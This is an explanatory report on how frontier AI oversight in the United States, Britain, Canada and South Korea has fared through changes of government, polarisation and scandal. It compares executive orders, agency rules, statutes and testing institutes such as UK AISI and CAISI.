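# Can governments keep regulating frontier AI through political disruption?

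## What does a government need in order to regulate frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. Governments started to oversee it only recently. In 2023 the United Kingdom founded an institute to test such models, and President Joe Biden ordered their US developers to report on them. In 2024 the European Union's AI Act, a statute that covers these models, came into force. Since 2023 Britain and the United States have both changed governments, Donald Trump has revoked Biden's order and later revived part of it in voluntary form, and AI has become an issue in American elections. Whether oversight can continue through such events depends on what it consists of and who can undo it.

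### What the law treats as frontier AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can be used in many different applications. Examples of frontier models from March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

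"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, because a company has to know before training whether the rules will apply. Lawmakers have therefore used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for capability. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. The count includes both the initial training run and later fine-tuning, and the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Biden's Executive Order 14110 also used 10^26, while the EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth as much, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

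Regulating by capability would be more direct, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained or even released. A fixed number, though, goes out of date. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

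### The parts of regulatory capacity

To oversee an industry, a government needs regulatory capacity, which consists of legal authority, expert staff, money, access to information and the ability to enforce rules. The regulator also needs independence, because without it the regulator may be unable to use these resources when its findings are unwelcome.

Legal authority is the power to require something of a company. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Britain has no equivalent. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced new plans in October 2026. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

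Britain is much stronger than the United States on staff and money. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, some of whom led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its American counterpart is CAISI, a testing centre within the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the spending package Congress was then completing allowed CAISI up to $10 million. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because the package also set aside at least $55 million for NIST's other work on measuring AI.

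Access matters most before a model's release, while the developer can still change or withhold it. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. A regulator can also lose access for reasons outside its control. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that UK AISI resumed testing frontier models in October 2026, after a period in which the Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States. UK AISI had lost access without any change in its own budget or mandate.

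Neither UK AISI nor CAISI is legally independent, since each sits inside a government department. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a separate watchdog to vet frontier models, according to press reports collected in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The proposal was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Such a watchdog would be further from ministers and probably closer to the industry, which was to have a say in its work.

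Enforcement is the ability to punish noncompliance. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill of June 2026, would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo two outside audits a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day of noncompliance (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). No federal regulator yet has such power over frontier developers as a class.

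### Four instruments, from weakest to strongest

A government can pursue the same goal through instruments of very different strength. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating these instruments as interchangeable, because a company that ignores voluntary guidance faces no penalty, even if the guidance describes good practice in more detail than a binding law does.

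A **voluntary agreement** is the weakest. Any official and any company can make one, and any signatory can walk away. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a two-page accord at the White House. The companies agreed to monitor their models, check their controls internally, hire an outside auditor and report the results to a board committee (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). A company that falsely claims to comply might still face trouble under consumer protection law, which US regulators already apply to companies' claims about AI safety, according to the National Law Review.

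An **executive order** is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue one, or revoke a predecessor's, without anyone else's approval. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), his own order of June 2026 closely resembles the requirement he had abolished from Biden's order, except that participation is voluntary. An executive order can only direct agencies to use powers that Congress has already granted, so it cannot give the president new powers over companies. Biden's reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Trump's order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, depends on Congress for funds and gives nobody a right to sue if agencies fail to carry it out.

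An **agency rule** binds companies directly. A department issues it under a power in an existing statute, usually after publishing a proposal, taking public comments and giving its reasons. A successor who wants to repeal the rule must normally follow the same steps, which can take a year or more, and courts can strike down a rule or a repeal that lacks good grounds. Congress can also cancel a rule by passing a law. Departments can issue some rules faster. On 16 November 2026, for example, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole through which Chinese AI developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres.

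Agencies can act even faster against a single company, and can reverse themselves just as fast. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public. Members of both parties questioned the legal basis, a legal technology firm sued, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month.

A **statute** is a law that a legislature passes. It is the hardest instrument to undo because repealing it takes another statute, although a court can strike it down and, in the United States, a federal law can override a state one (preemption). But many statutes create a duty and leave the details to later rules, and all of them depend on funding. A legislature can also postpone a statute's obligations, as the EU did in 2026 with several of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

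### Where a bill can stop in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, partly because a bill has to pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical form and then go to the president.

Most bills die in committee. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the 269-page Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split it up instead. Eleven of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules for the largest models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to another committee to wait for a hearing. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Committee leaders also want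 to protect their jurisdictions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming leaders lobbied against a single House panel on AI after the November elections.

In the Senate, a minority can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes, though some budget bills are exempt. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, so an AI bill that every Democrat supports will still need four Republican votes.

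The president can then veto the bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats, who won at least 259 House seats, would need many Republican votes in both chambers. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in several AI measures but considers their scope and timing uncertain while one party holds Congress and the other the White House. Lawmakers also still disagreed in early December 2026 on whether federal rules should override state ones, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

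These obstacles explain why members of Congress attach AI provisions to bills that have to pass. The main ones are the spending bills that keep the government open and the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy. A provision inside such a bill gets floor time it might never get alone, and anyone who wants to stop it at the final stage, including the president, has to reject the whole bill. In December 2025 Congress used the defence act to pass provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, but it made little progress on a general framework (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A year later members of both parties were trying to put limits on chip exports into the next defence act. The method favours short provisions with some link to defence or spending, and opponents of AI regulation can use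 it too.

### Parliamentary systems

In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government comes from the majority in the lower house and controls most of that house's timetable. No president can veto its bills, and the House of Lords can delay most of them by about a year but cannot block them permanently. A British government with a secure majority could therefore pass an AI law within months.

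A government can also lose its leader within months. Keir Starmer resigned as UK prime minister in July 2026, two years after a landslide victory. Andy Burnham replaced him without a general election and became the seventh person to hold the office since 2016 (Lawless, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*).

British AI policy shows that a government able to legislate quickly may still not do so. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but more than a year later the government had introduced no bill. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) attributes the delay to competing priorities. There was still no bill in the first months under Burnham, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play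 Catch Up*. A Labour backbencher, Alex Sobel, introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence, but bills without government support rarely become law. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham has since announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and has asked the companies for transparency, which remains voluntary.

### Four kinds of political disruption

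Political disruption is anything in politics that interrupts normal policymaking or enforcement. Four kinds matter for frontier AI, and they can overlap.

A **change of government** puts new people in charge of the executive, through an election or the replacement of a leader. It first threatens legal authority that rests on executive orders, because the new leader can cancel them immediately. In Britain, unfinished bills are similarly vulnerable, because a new prime minister may drop them or give them low priority.

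A **hostile administration** is a government that opposes the mission of an oversight body it controls. The term does not imply that either side is right. Trump's 2026 order, for instance, defends his removal of Biden-era constraints as a way to free innovation and investment. Expert staff are the part of a regulator's capacity most exposed to a hostile administration, which can often reassign people or leave posts empty without asking the legislature. Funding is somewhat better protected. When Trump proposed deep cuts to science agencies for 2026, Congress largely rejected them and set NIST's budget nearly half a billion dollars above his request.

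**Polarisation** is the sorting of opinion on an issue along party lines, with the parties moving apart. Existing staff and budgets may carry on for years, but polarisation first reduces the chance of new legal authority, especially in the US Senate, where getting 60 votes nearly always requires support from both parties. The FRONTIER Act began with a sponsor from each party, but by November 2026 Trahan was rewriting it and was prepared to go ahead without Obernolte.

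**Scandal**, meaning alleged misconduct that dominates political attention, probably threatens enforcement first, because enforcement needs officials with time and credibility. For example, the *New York Times* reported that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department. Commerce maintained that it had followed proper procedure. After a scandal over the private life of Nvidia's chief executive broke in autumn 2026, House Democrats opened an inquiry into the commerce secretary's own role. The pressure also pushed enforcement forward, and on 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed on its list of companies subject to trade restrictions.

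### Why an interruption may cost more in AI

Every regulated industry goes through elections and scandals, but AI changes more in the meantime than other industries do. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at the frontier; fifteen months later the US government was in dispute with Anthropic over Mythos 5 and Fable 5. UK AISI has found that the length of some cybersecurity tasks that AI systems can complete without human direction doubles roughly every eight months, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. At that rate the length would about quadruple in the sixteen months between the end of Biden's order and the signing of Trump's, and it would grow 64-fold over a four-year presidential term. These figures suggest how far a regulator can fall behind, though they extend a trend in one kind of test and do not measure danger.

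Laws and institutions change more slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its provisions on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A testing institute that loses its engineers has to compete with AI companies to replace them. Legislatures can sometimes move faster. California enacted SB 53 less than nine months after it was introduced, although the state had already debated an earlier frontier AI bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

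Rapid change also gives governments a reason to drop rules. A requirement that fits one year's models may be a pointless burden two years later, in which case an interruption that removes it does little harm. A government can restore a budget or reissue an order after an interruption, but if it loses access to unreleased models, it can't test those released in the meantime early enough to affect the decision to release them.

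## Which AI policies survive a change of government?

In the four weeks around New Year 2025, AI policy fared differently in three countries going through political upheaval. South Korea's National Assembly passed an AI law on 26 December 2024, twelve days after it impeached the president. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced on 6 January that he would resign and suspended Parliament, which ended an AI bill that had been before it for two and a half years. In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January. Britain's Labour government promised an AI bill in July 2024 but still hadn't introduced one when it changed its leader two years later. However, the testing institute that the previous Conservative government set up is still operating.

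### What ended with Biden's order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, about three months after the White House had said it was drafting one. Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies. The duties on frontier developers were in section 4.2, whose text is in the Federal Register (2023). The Commerce Department was to collect three kinds of information from any company that was developing a model above the computing threshold, or intended to:

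- its training activities, and how it protected them against intruders;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, such as helping to build a biological weapon.

The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

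These duties applied before Commerce had written a formal rule, but the department never finished writing one. It published a proposal on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. Developers would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). A second proposal, from January 2024, would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Neither was final when Biden left office, and Trump froze all unfinished rules on his first day, as ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?* sets out. (ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards.)

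A final rule would have been harder to remove than Biden's executive order, but only if Commerce had finished it early. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel rules from the last months of the old one by simple majority. In 2025, this applied to rules completed after about mid-August 2024. Commerce therefore had roughly nine months after Biden signed the order to finalize the reporting requirement and protect it from this kind of repeal, but it took longer than that just to publish a proposal.

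Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), revoked Biden's AI order along with 77 of his other orders and memoranda. Its statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but not AI.

Trump gave his reasons on AI three days later, in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). The order credits the United States' lead in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs. It says that some existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems must be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), more bluntly called Biden's requirements onerous and unnecessary, and said they would stifle private innovation and threaten American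 technological leadership. Some Republicans in Congress also objected on legal grounds, because they thought Biden had misused the Defense Production Act, a law for securing industrial supplies in the national interest, to collect information about software.

The complaint about ideological bias has little bearing on section 4.2, which dealt with security, ownership and dangerous capabilities, but the complaints about burden and legal authority do apply. The size of the burden is hard to judge because the quarterly reports never started.

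### What outlived the order

Cancelling Biden's order did not undo everything agencies had done under it. Executive Order 14179 directed three presidential advisers to review those actions and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. Where that would take time, agencies were to grant every exemption the law allowed. Whether each part of Biden's policy survived therefore depended on its legal basis and on whether the new administration had a use for it.

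The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, survived because the Commerce Department had created it under its own older powers. It launched a day after Biden's executive order, and many people thought the order had created it. The voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the institute's parent agency, dates from January 2023, before the order, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it remains in effect. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 also continued, but as Prabhakar and colleagues point out, it supports research and coordination and does not set general rules for private companies.

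Continuity was clearest in the rules for the government's own use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, replaced two Biden-era memoranda with new ones. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) finds the continuity more striking than the change. Agencies kept their chief AI officers (a post Biden created), governance boards and public inventories of AI systems. They still had to test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects and monitor their performance, though the compliance deadline moved from December 2024 to April 2026.

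Some of these rules did not survive. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) follows them from the point of view of someone whose benefits or job application an AI system has helped to decide. AI inventories began in December 2020, under Trump's first administration, and lasted through both changes of president. The duty to tell people that an agency had used AI, and to let them opt out, began in 2024 and ended a year later, but rights of appeal and human oversight remained.

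Biden left Trump's 2019 and 2020 AI orders in force. Since 2019, presidents of both parties have mostly kept each other's instructions on how the government should promote and use AI, but the only set of duties on frontier developers did not survive the first change of party. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China have survived even though they cost companies a great deal. They began in Trump's first term, Biden expanded them, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) observed that they fitted Trump's "America First" agenda. In May 2025, Trump's administration dropped Biden's last and broadest chip rule but kept the restrictions on China in altered form.

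The United States lost a common plan as well as the reporting duty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies the use of an executive order to coordinate the whole government as the part of Biden's policy that did not survive. Biden's order had given dozens of agencies tasks and deadlines, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

### Two legislatures in the same winter

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act on 16 June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The Act would have put duties on companies that built or ran "high-impact" AI systems and left most of the detail to later regulations. Fines for the worst offences could have reached C$25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever was higher. Critics objected that the government had barely consulted anyone before introducing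 the Act, that its key terms were vague, and that the commissioner enforcing it would work inside the ministry responsible for promoting the industry. In late 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed many amendments, including duties for general-purpose models, which the original text did not mention.

Bundling AI with privacy slowed the bill down. The House of Commons sent it to committee in April 2023, and members began voting on individual clauses a year later. They started with the privacy part and were still working on it when the parliamentary session ended. The House had also got little done since late September 2024 because of a dispute over documents about a green technology fund.

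Trudeau resigned because his party had turned against him. His finance minister had quit in December and his poll ratings were poor, but AI played no part. To give the Liberals time to choose a successor, he had the governor general prorogue Parliament. This ended the session, and every unfinished government bill lapsed. The House can vote to restore such bills when a new session opens, but the new prime minister, Mark Carney, called an election on 23 March 2025, the day before Parliament was due back.

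The Liberals, who had written the bill, won the election but did not bring the old text back. Carney appointed a minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and would pay more attention to the economic benefits. The prorogation had ended the bill in January, but the government chose not to revive it, and a bill with fewer critics might have had a better chance. Canada's AI Safety Institute, which Trudeau's government had launched in November 2024 without waiting for the Act, continued under Carney.

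South Korea passed its AI Basic Act during a far worse disruption. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and banned political activity, including the National Assembly's. Lawmakers got past soldiers into the Assembly building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and on 14 December they impeached Yoon. The Assembly passed the act on 26 December, with 260 of the 264 participating members in favour. That same day, the parties were fighting over appointments to the court that would try Yoon, and the next day the Assembly impeached the acting president.

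Most of the work on the Act was done before the crisis. Bills on AI had been in the Assembly since 2020, and an earlier merged bill lapsed when the previous Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The new Assembly combined 19 bills from members of different parties into one, which the technology committee approved on 26 November, a week before martial law. Only the legal review committee and the final vote remained. A crisis in September, before the technology committee had approved the bill, would probably have disrupted it more.

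The parties also agreed about the content. The Act funds AI research, data centres and training. It also requires operators to label AI-generated material and manage the risks of high-impact systems, and it sets safety duties for models above a computing threshold. Its penalties are mild, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars). Agreement mattered because an acting president can still veto bills. On 19 December, Han Duck-soo, then acting president, vetoed six bills that the opposition had passed over the objections of Yoon's party. The AI Act had the support of both main parties, and Han's successor as acting president, Choi Sang-mok, promulgated it on 21 January 2025.

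The constitution helped too. Korea's president cannot lawfully suspend or dissolve the Assembly, so once martial law had failed, the legislature could continue with its agenda while the executive collapsed. In Canada, by contrast, a prime minister in trouble can close Parliament by asking the governor general.

Korea's government changed again before the Act took effect. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung won the election in June. Lee's Democratic Party had been the largest in the Assembly that passed the Act, so he inherited a law his own side had voted for. One of the party's lawmakers proposed delaying the Act's regulatory duties by three years, but the Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. The government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. Korea's experience therefore shows how a law can be adopted in a crisis, but it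 does not yet show how firmly the state will enforce it.

### Britain's missing bill

On 17 July 2024 the new Labour government said in its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, that it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Early in 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) listed Britain among the jurisdictions set to legislate on frontier AI that year.

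Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* describes how the government's plans for AI legislation stalled. People in Westminster said ministers had a draft bill ready for the end of 2024, but none appeared. A consultation that the government had said it would open in late 2025 had not opened by spring 2026. The author sponsors a rival AI bill and is impatient for legislation, but the absence of a government bill is not in dispute. His more telling point is that ministers did not act even though they still publicly agreed that frontier AI would need primary legislation.

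Starmer's fall cannot explain why his government had not introduced the bill. When he announced his resignation on 22 June 2026, the government had been in office for 23 months with a very large majority.

AI does not explain Starmer's fall either. Labour won 412 seats in 2024 with only about a third of the vote, then lost much of its support. Business Standard's *Starmer has resigned, but what can new PM do differently* describes his reversals on major policies and the damage from appointing Peter Mandelson ambassador to Washington, once the extent of Mandelson's links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein became known. Outlook India's *Starmer Resigns as UK Prime Minister; Andy Burnham Leads Labour Succession Race* (2026) adds unpopular welfare policies and a slow economic recovery. Labour's estimated national share in the English local elections of May 2026 was 15 per cent. In June, Andy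 Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, won a by-election in Makerfield with more than half the vote, which made him eligible to replace Starmer, and colleagues persuaded Starmer to resign. Lawless reports that 379 of the 403 Labour MPs nominated Burnham, the only candidate. He became party leader on 17 July and prime minister on 20 July.

The day before taking office, Burnham scrapped his predecessor's plan to make every employee hold a digital identity document, according to Geo News' *Andy Burnham becomes UK prime minister after meeting King Charles* (2026). He neither dropped nor took up the promised AI bill. His AI minister said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Mondaq reports that the next King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027, since the present session opened only in May 2026. Waiting for that speech would be a matter of convention more than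 law, because a government can introduce a bill at any time in a session.

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", where systems might improve themselves without human direction. 10 Downing Street's release on his statements lists four "guardrails" he wants countries to agree on: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check them; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the wrong hands. He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt these in a "Manchester Compact". At home, the government will pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires operators of essential services, data centres and some IT companies to report serious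 attacks within 24 hours, but the release mentions no bill on frontier developers.

### Why Britain's testing institute lasted

UK AISI has now worked under three prime ministers. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded it in November 2023 out of a taskforce that was then about seven months old, and it has continued under Starmer and Burnham, both Labour. No statute protects it, and a minister could close it without a vote in Parliament, so its legal form cannot explain its survival.

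One likely reason is that each prime minister found the institute useful. Burnham relied on its letter about the growing risks, asked it to propose international standards before the G20's Miami meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries and to the companies. His government's budget also provided £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier AI, though the money also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

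In February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that the new name may have reflected a wish to sound more like Britain's American allies, and finds that the institute's basic objectives stayed the same.

A third reason UK AISI has survived is that it has no power to compel companies to do anything, and an institute that imposes no burdens makes few enemies. In 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, and the institute could not require it to. The promised bill, by contrast, would have imposed burdens on some of the world's richest companies, and the government kept putting it off. Britain has therefore had continuity in its institute but not in regulation.

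The table below compares the cases. Times start at the first formal step. For unfinished bills, they end when the bill lapsed or at the end of November 2026.

| Policy | Instrument | Time to make | What ended it or saved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duties for frontier developers | Executive order | About 3 months | Trump revoked the order on his first day, before Commerce had finished the rule |
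| US rules for agencies' own use of AI | OMB memoranda | About 5 months after Biden's order | Trump's OMB rewrote them and kept most of the content |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Government bill | Over 30 months, unfinished | Prorogation and an election ended it; the re-elected party did not revive it |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Statute | About 7 months, after four years of earlier attempts | Both main parties backed it, and the technology committee had finished before the crisis |
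| UK bill on the most powerful models | Promise in a King's Speech | Over 28 months with no bill | Two prime ministers failed to introduce it |
| UK AISI | Unit inside a government department | About 7 months | Prime ministers of both parties found it useful |

### How long orders, programmes and laws usually last

Political scientists have measured the durability of American policies over much longer periods. Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017) uses survival analysis to study revocations of executive orders from 1937 to 2013. This method estimates the chance that an order still in force will be revoked in a given year, and how that chance varies with circumstances. Thrower finds that the chance depends both on features fixed when a president signs the order and on political conditions that change later, such as who holds the White House.

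In 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a single order revoking more than 360 earlier executive orders, which the White House called obsolete or inactive. These make up about 23 per cent of all the revocations in Thrower's data, and her main effects are weaker when that order is excluded. A large share of revocations are therefore housekeeping, and the average lifespan of an order is weak evidence of how long one will last if the other party has campaigned against it.

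Counts of orders revoked in a president's first year are closer to the American case. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in 2001, Barack Obama nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump eleven of Obama's in 2017. Each count was between 3 and 7 per cent of the orders the predecessor had signed. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked 67 of Biden's 162 executive orders (41 per cent) in one document, which also revoked eleven memoranda. An estimate of the risk to Biden's AI order based on the earlier record would have been far too low.

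Programmes that Congress creates by law also end more often than people assume. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and recorded separately whether Congress ended each one, restructured it or changed its funding. As they expected, programmes were most at risk when the parties' strength in Congress differed most from what it had been when the programme was created. The number of programmes that ended jumped in Reagan's first year, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*.

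The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that a programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. If that risk stays constant, between 15 and 19 per cent of young programmes will have ended or changed form after one four-year presidential term, and between 34 and 40 per cent after ten years. A change of form can also be an improvement.

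Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan studied how long major statutes last before Congress amends them substantially. *Executive action that lasts* cites their work, along with that of Berry, Burden and Howell, as evidence that a law's lifespan depends on present and future party coalitions. It qualifies this by noting that opponents who cannot repeal a law can still fight over how agencies carry it out and steer it away from its purpose, and that many effects of an executive action remain after it is revoked. American officials still had what they learned from developers' reports in 2024 after the order was revoked, although that information has aged quickly.

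### How far the findings carry over to AI

Nearly all AI oversight is less than ten years old, when the risk is highest according to Patashnik's figures. The finding about party control also fits events in Washington, where a president from the opposing party revoked the order, and in Seoul, where a new president kept a law that his own party had helped to pass.

The comparison with federal programmes is also weaker because most programmes pay money or provide services to people who will defend them, whereas the benefits of frontier AI oversight are spread over the whole public and a few large companies bear the cost. Testing institutes are a partial exception. ARI and a trade association gathered more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, to support establishing the US institute in statute. The Biden reporting duty had no comparable business coalition. This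 may partly explain why the institute lasted and the duty did not, though the evidence is only a couple of cases.

Studies of durability also leave out policies that never came into force, which is how regulation failed in two of the four countries. Canada's bill and Britain's promised one would not appear in any of these datasets. A government that guards only against repeal overlooks the period before a law exists, which is longer and more dangerous. The data are also all American, and a British AI Act might be less durable than an American one because a British government with a secure majority can change the law quickly.

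Formal survival can also mislead, because a requirement can stay on the books through changes of government without being carried out. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal AI requirements in which researchers could verify from public records the implementation of fewer than 40 per cent.

Finally, a rule for AI models may remain in force and still fail to cover the systems it was meant for. Caputo argued in early 2025 that companies were improving models by means other than larger initial training runs, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, and that laws with a threshold for training computation would become less effective as this continued. Biden's order, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's Basic Act all set such a threshold. Governments that adopt these rules need to protect them from the next government and also ensure that officials have the expertise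 and authority to keep them up to date.

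## How can an administration weaken an oversight body without abolishing it?

CAISI outlived Biden's executive order but has since lost influence. Closing an agency attracts attention and may require a vote in Congress. An administration can get some of the same effect without a vote by leaving the top job empty, rewriting the agency's mission or making decisions without its experts. All three have happened to CAISI since January 2025, although some had purposes other than weakening it.

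### Staff and money

The Commerce Department created CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became its first director three months later. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test major new models before release. Kelly left in February 2025, shortly after Trump took office. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that the institute's staff were left out of that month's international AI summit in Paris and that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people. Fortune (2025) judged the institute "effectively done for".

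That prediction was wrong, but NIST did shrink. Kevin Stine, who runs its Information Technology Laboratory, said at the start of 2026 that the agency had lost more than 700 positions in a year through resignations and similar departures (CyberScoop, 2026). His own laboratory had lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) puts NIST's loss at 17 per cent, against about 10 per cent for the federal civilian workforce. None of these figures is for CAISI alone.

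CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. By that count, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. It also has more than three times the staff.

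Congress allowed the institute the same $10 million for 2024, when Biden was president, so cuts under Trump do not explain the gap in funding. But a flat budget weakens a testing body over time if it has more models to test and each takes more work.

### A new name and a revised mission

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the centre's main role more or less unchanged, since it would still evaluate models, write voluntary guidance and be the industry's main contact in government.

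The revised mission shifted the centre's emphasis. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current web page, directs staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which gives them less reason to study dangers not yet demonstrated. The centre must also compare American systems with those of adversaries and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That last task makes the centre partly an advocate for the companies whose models it tests.

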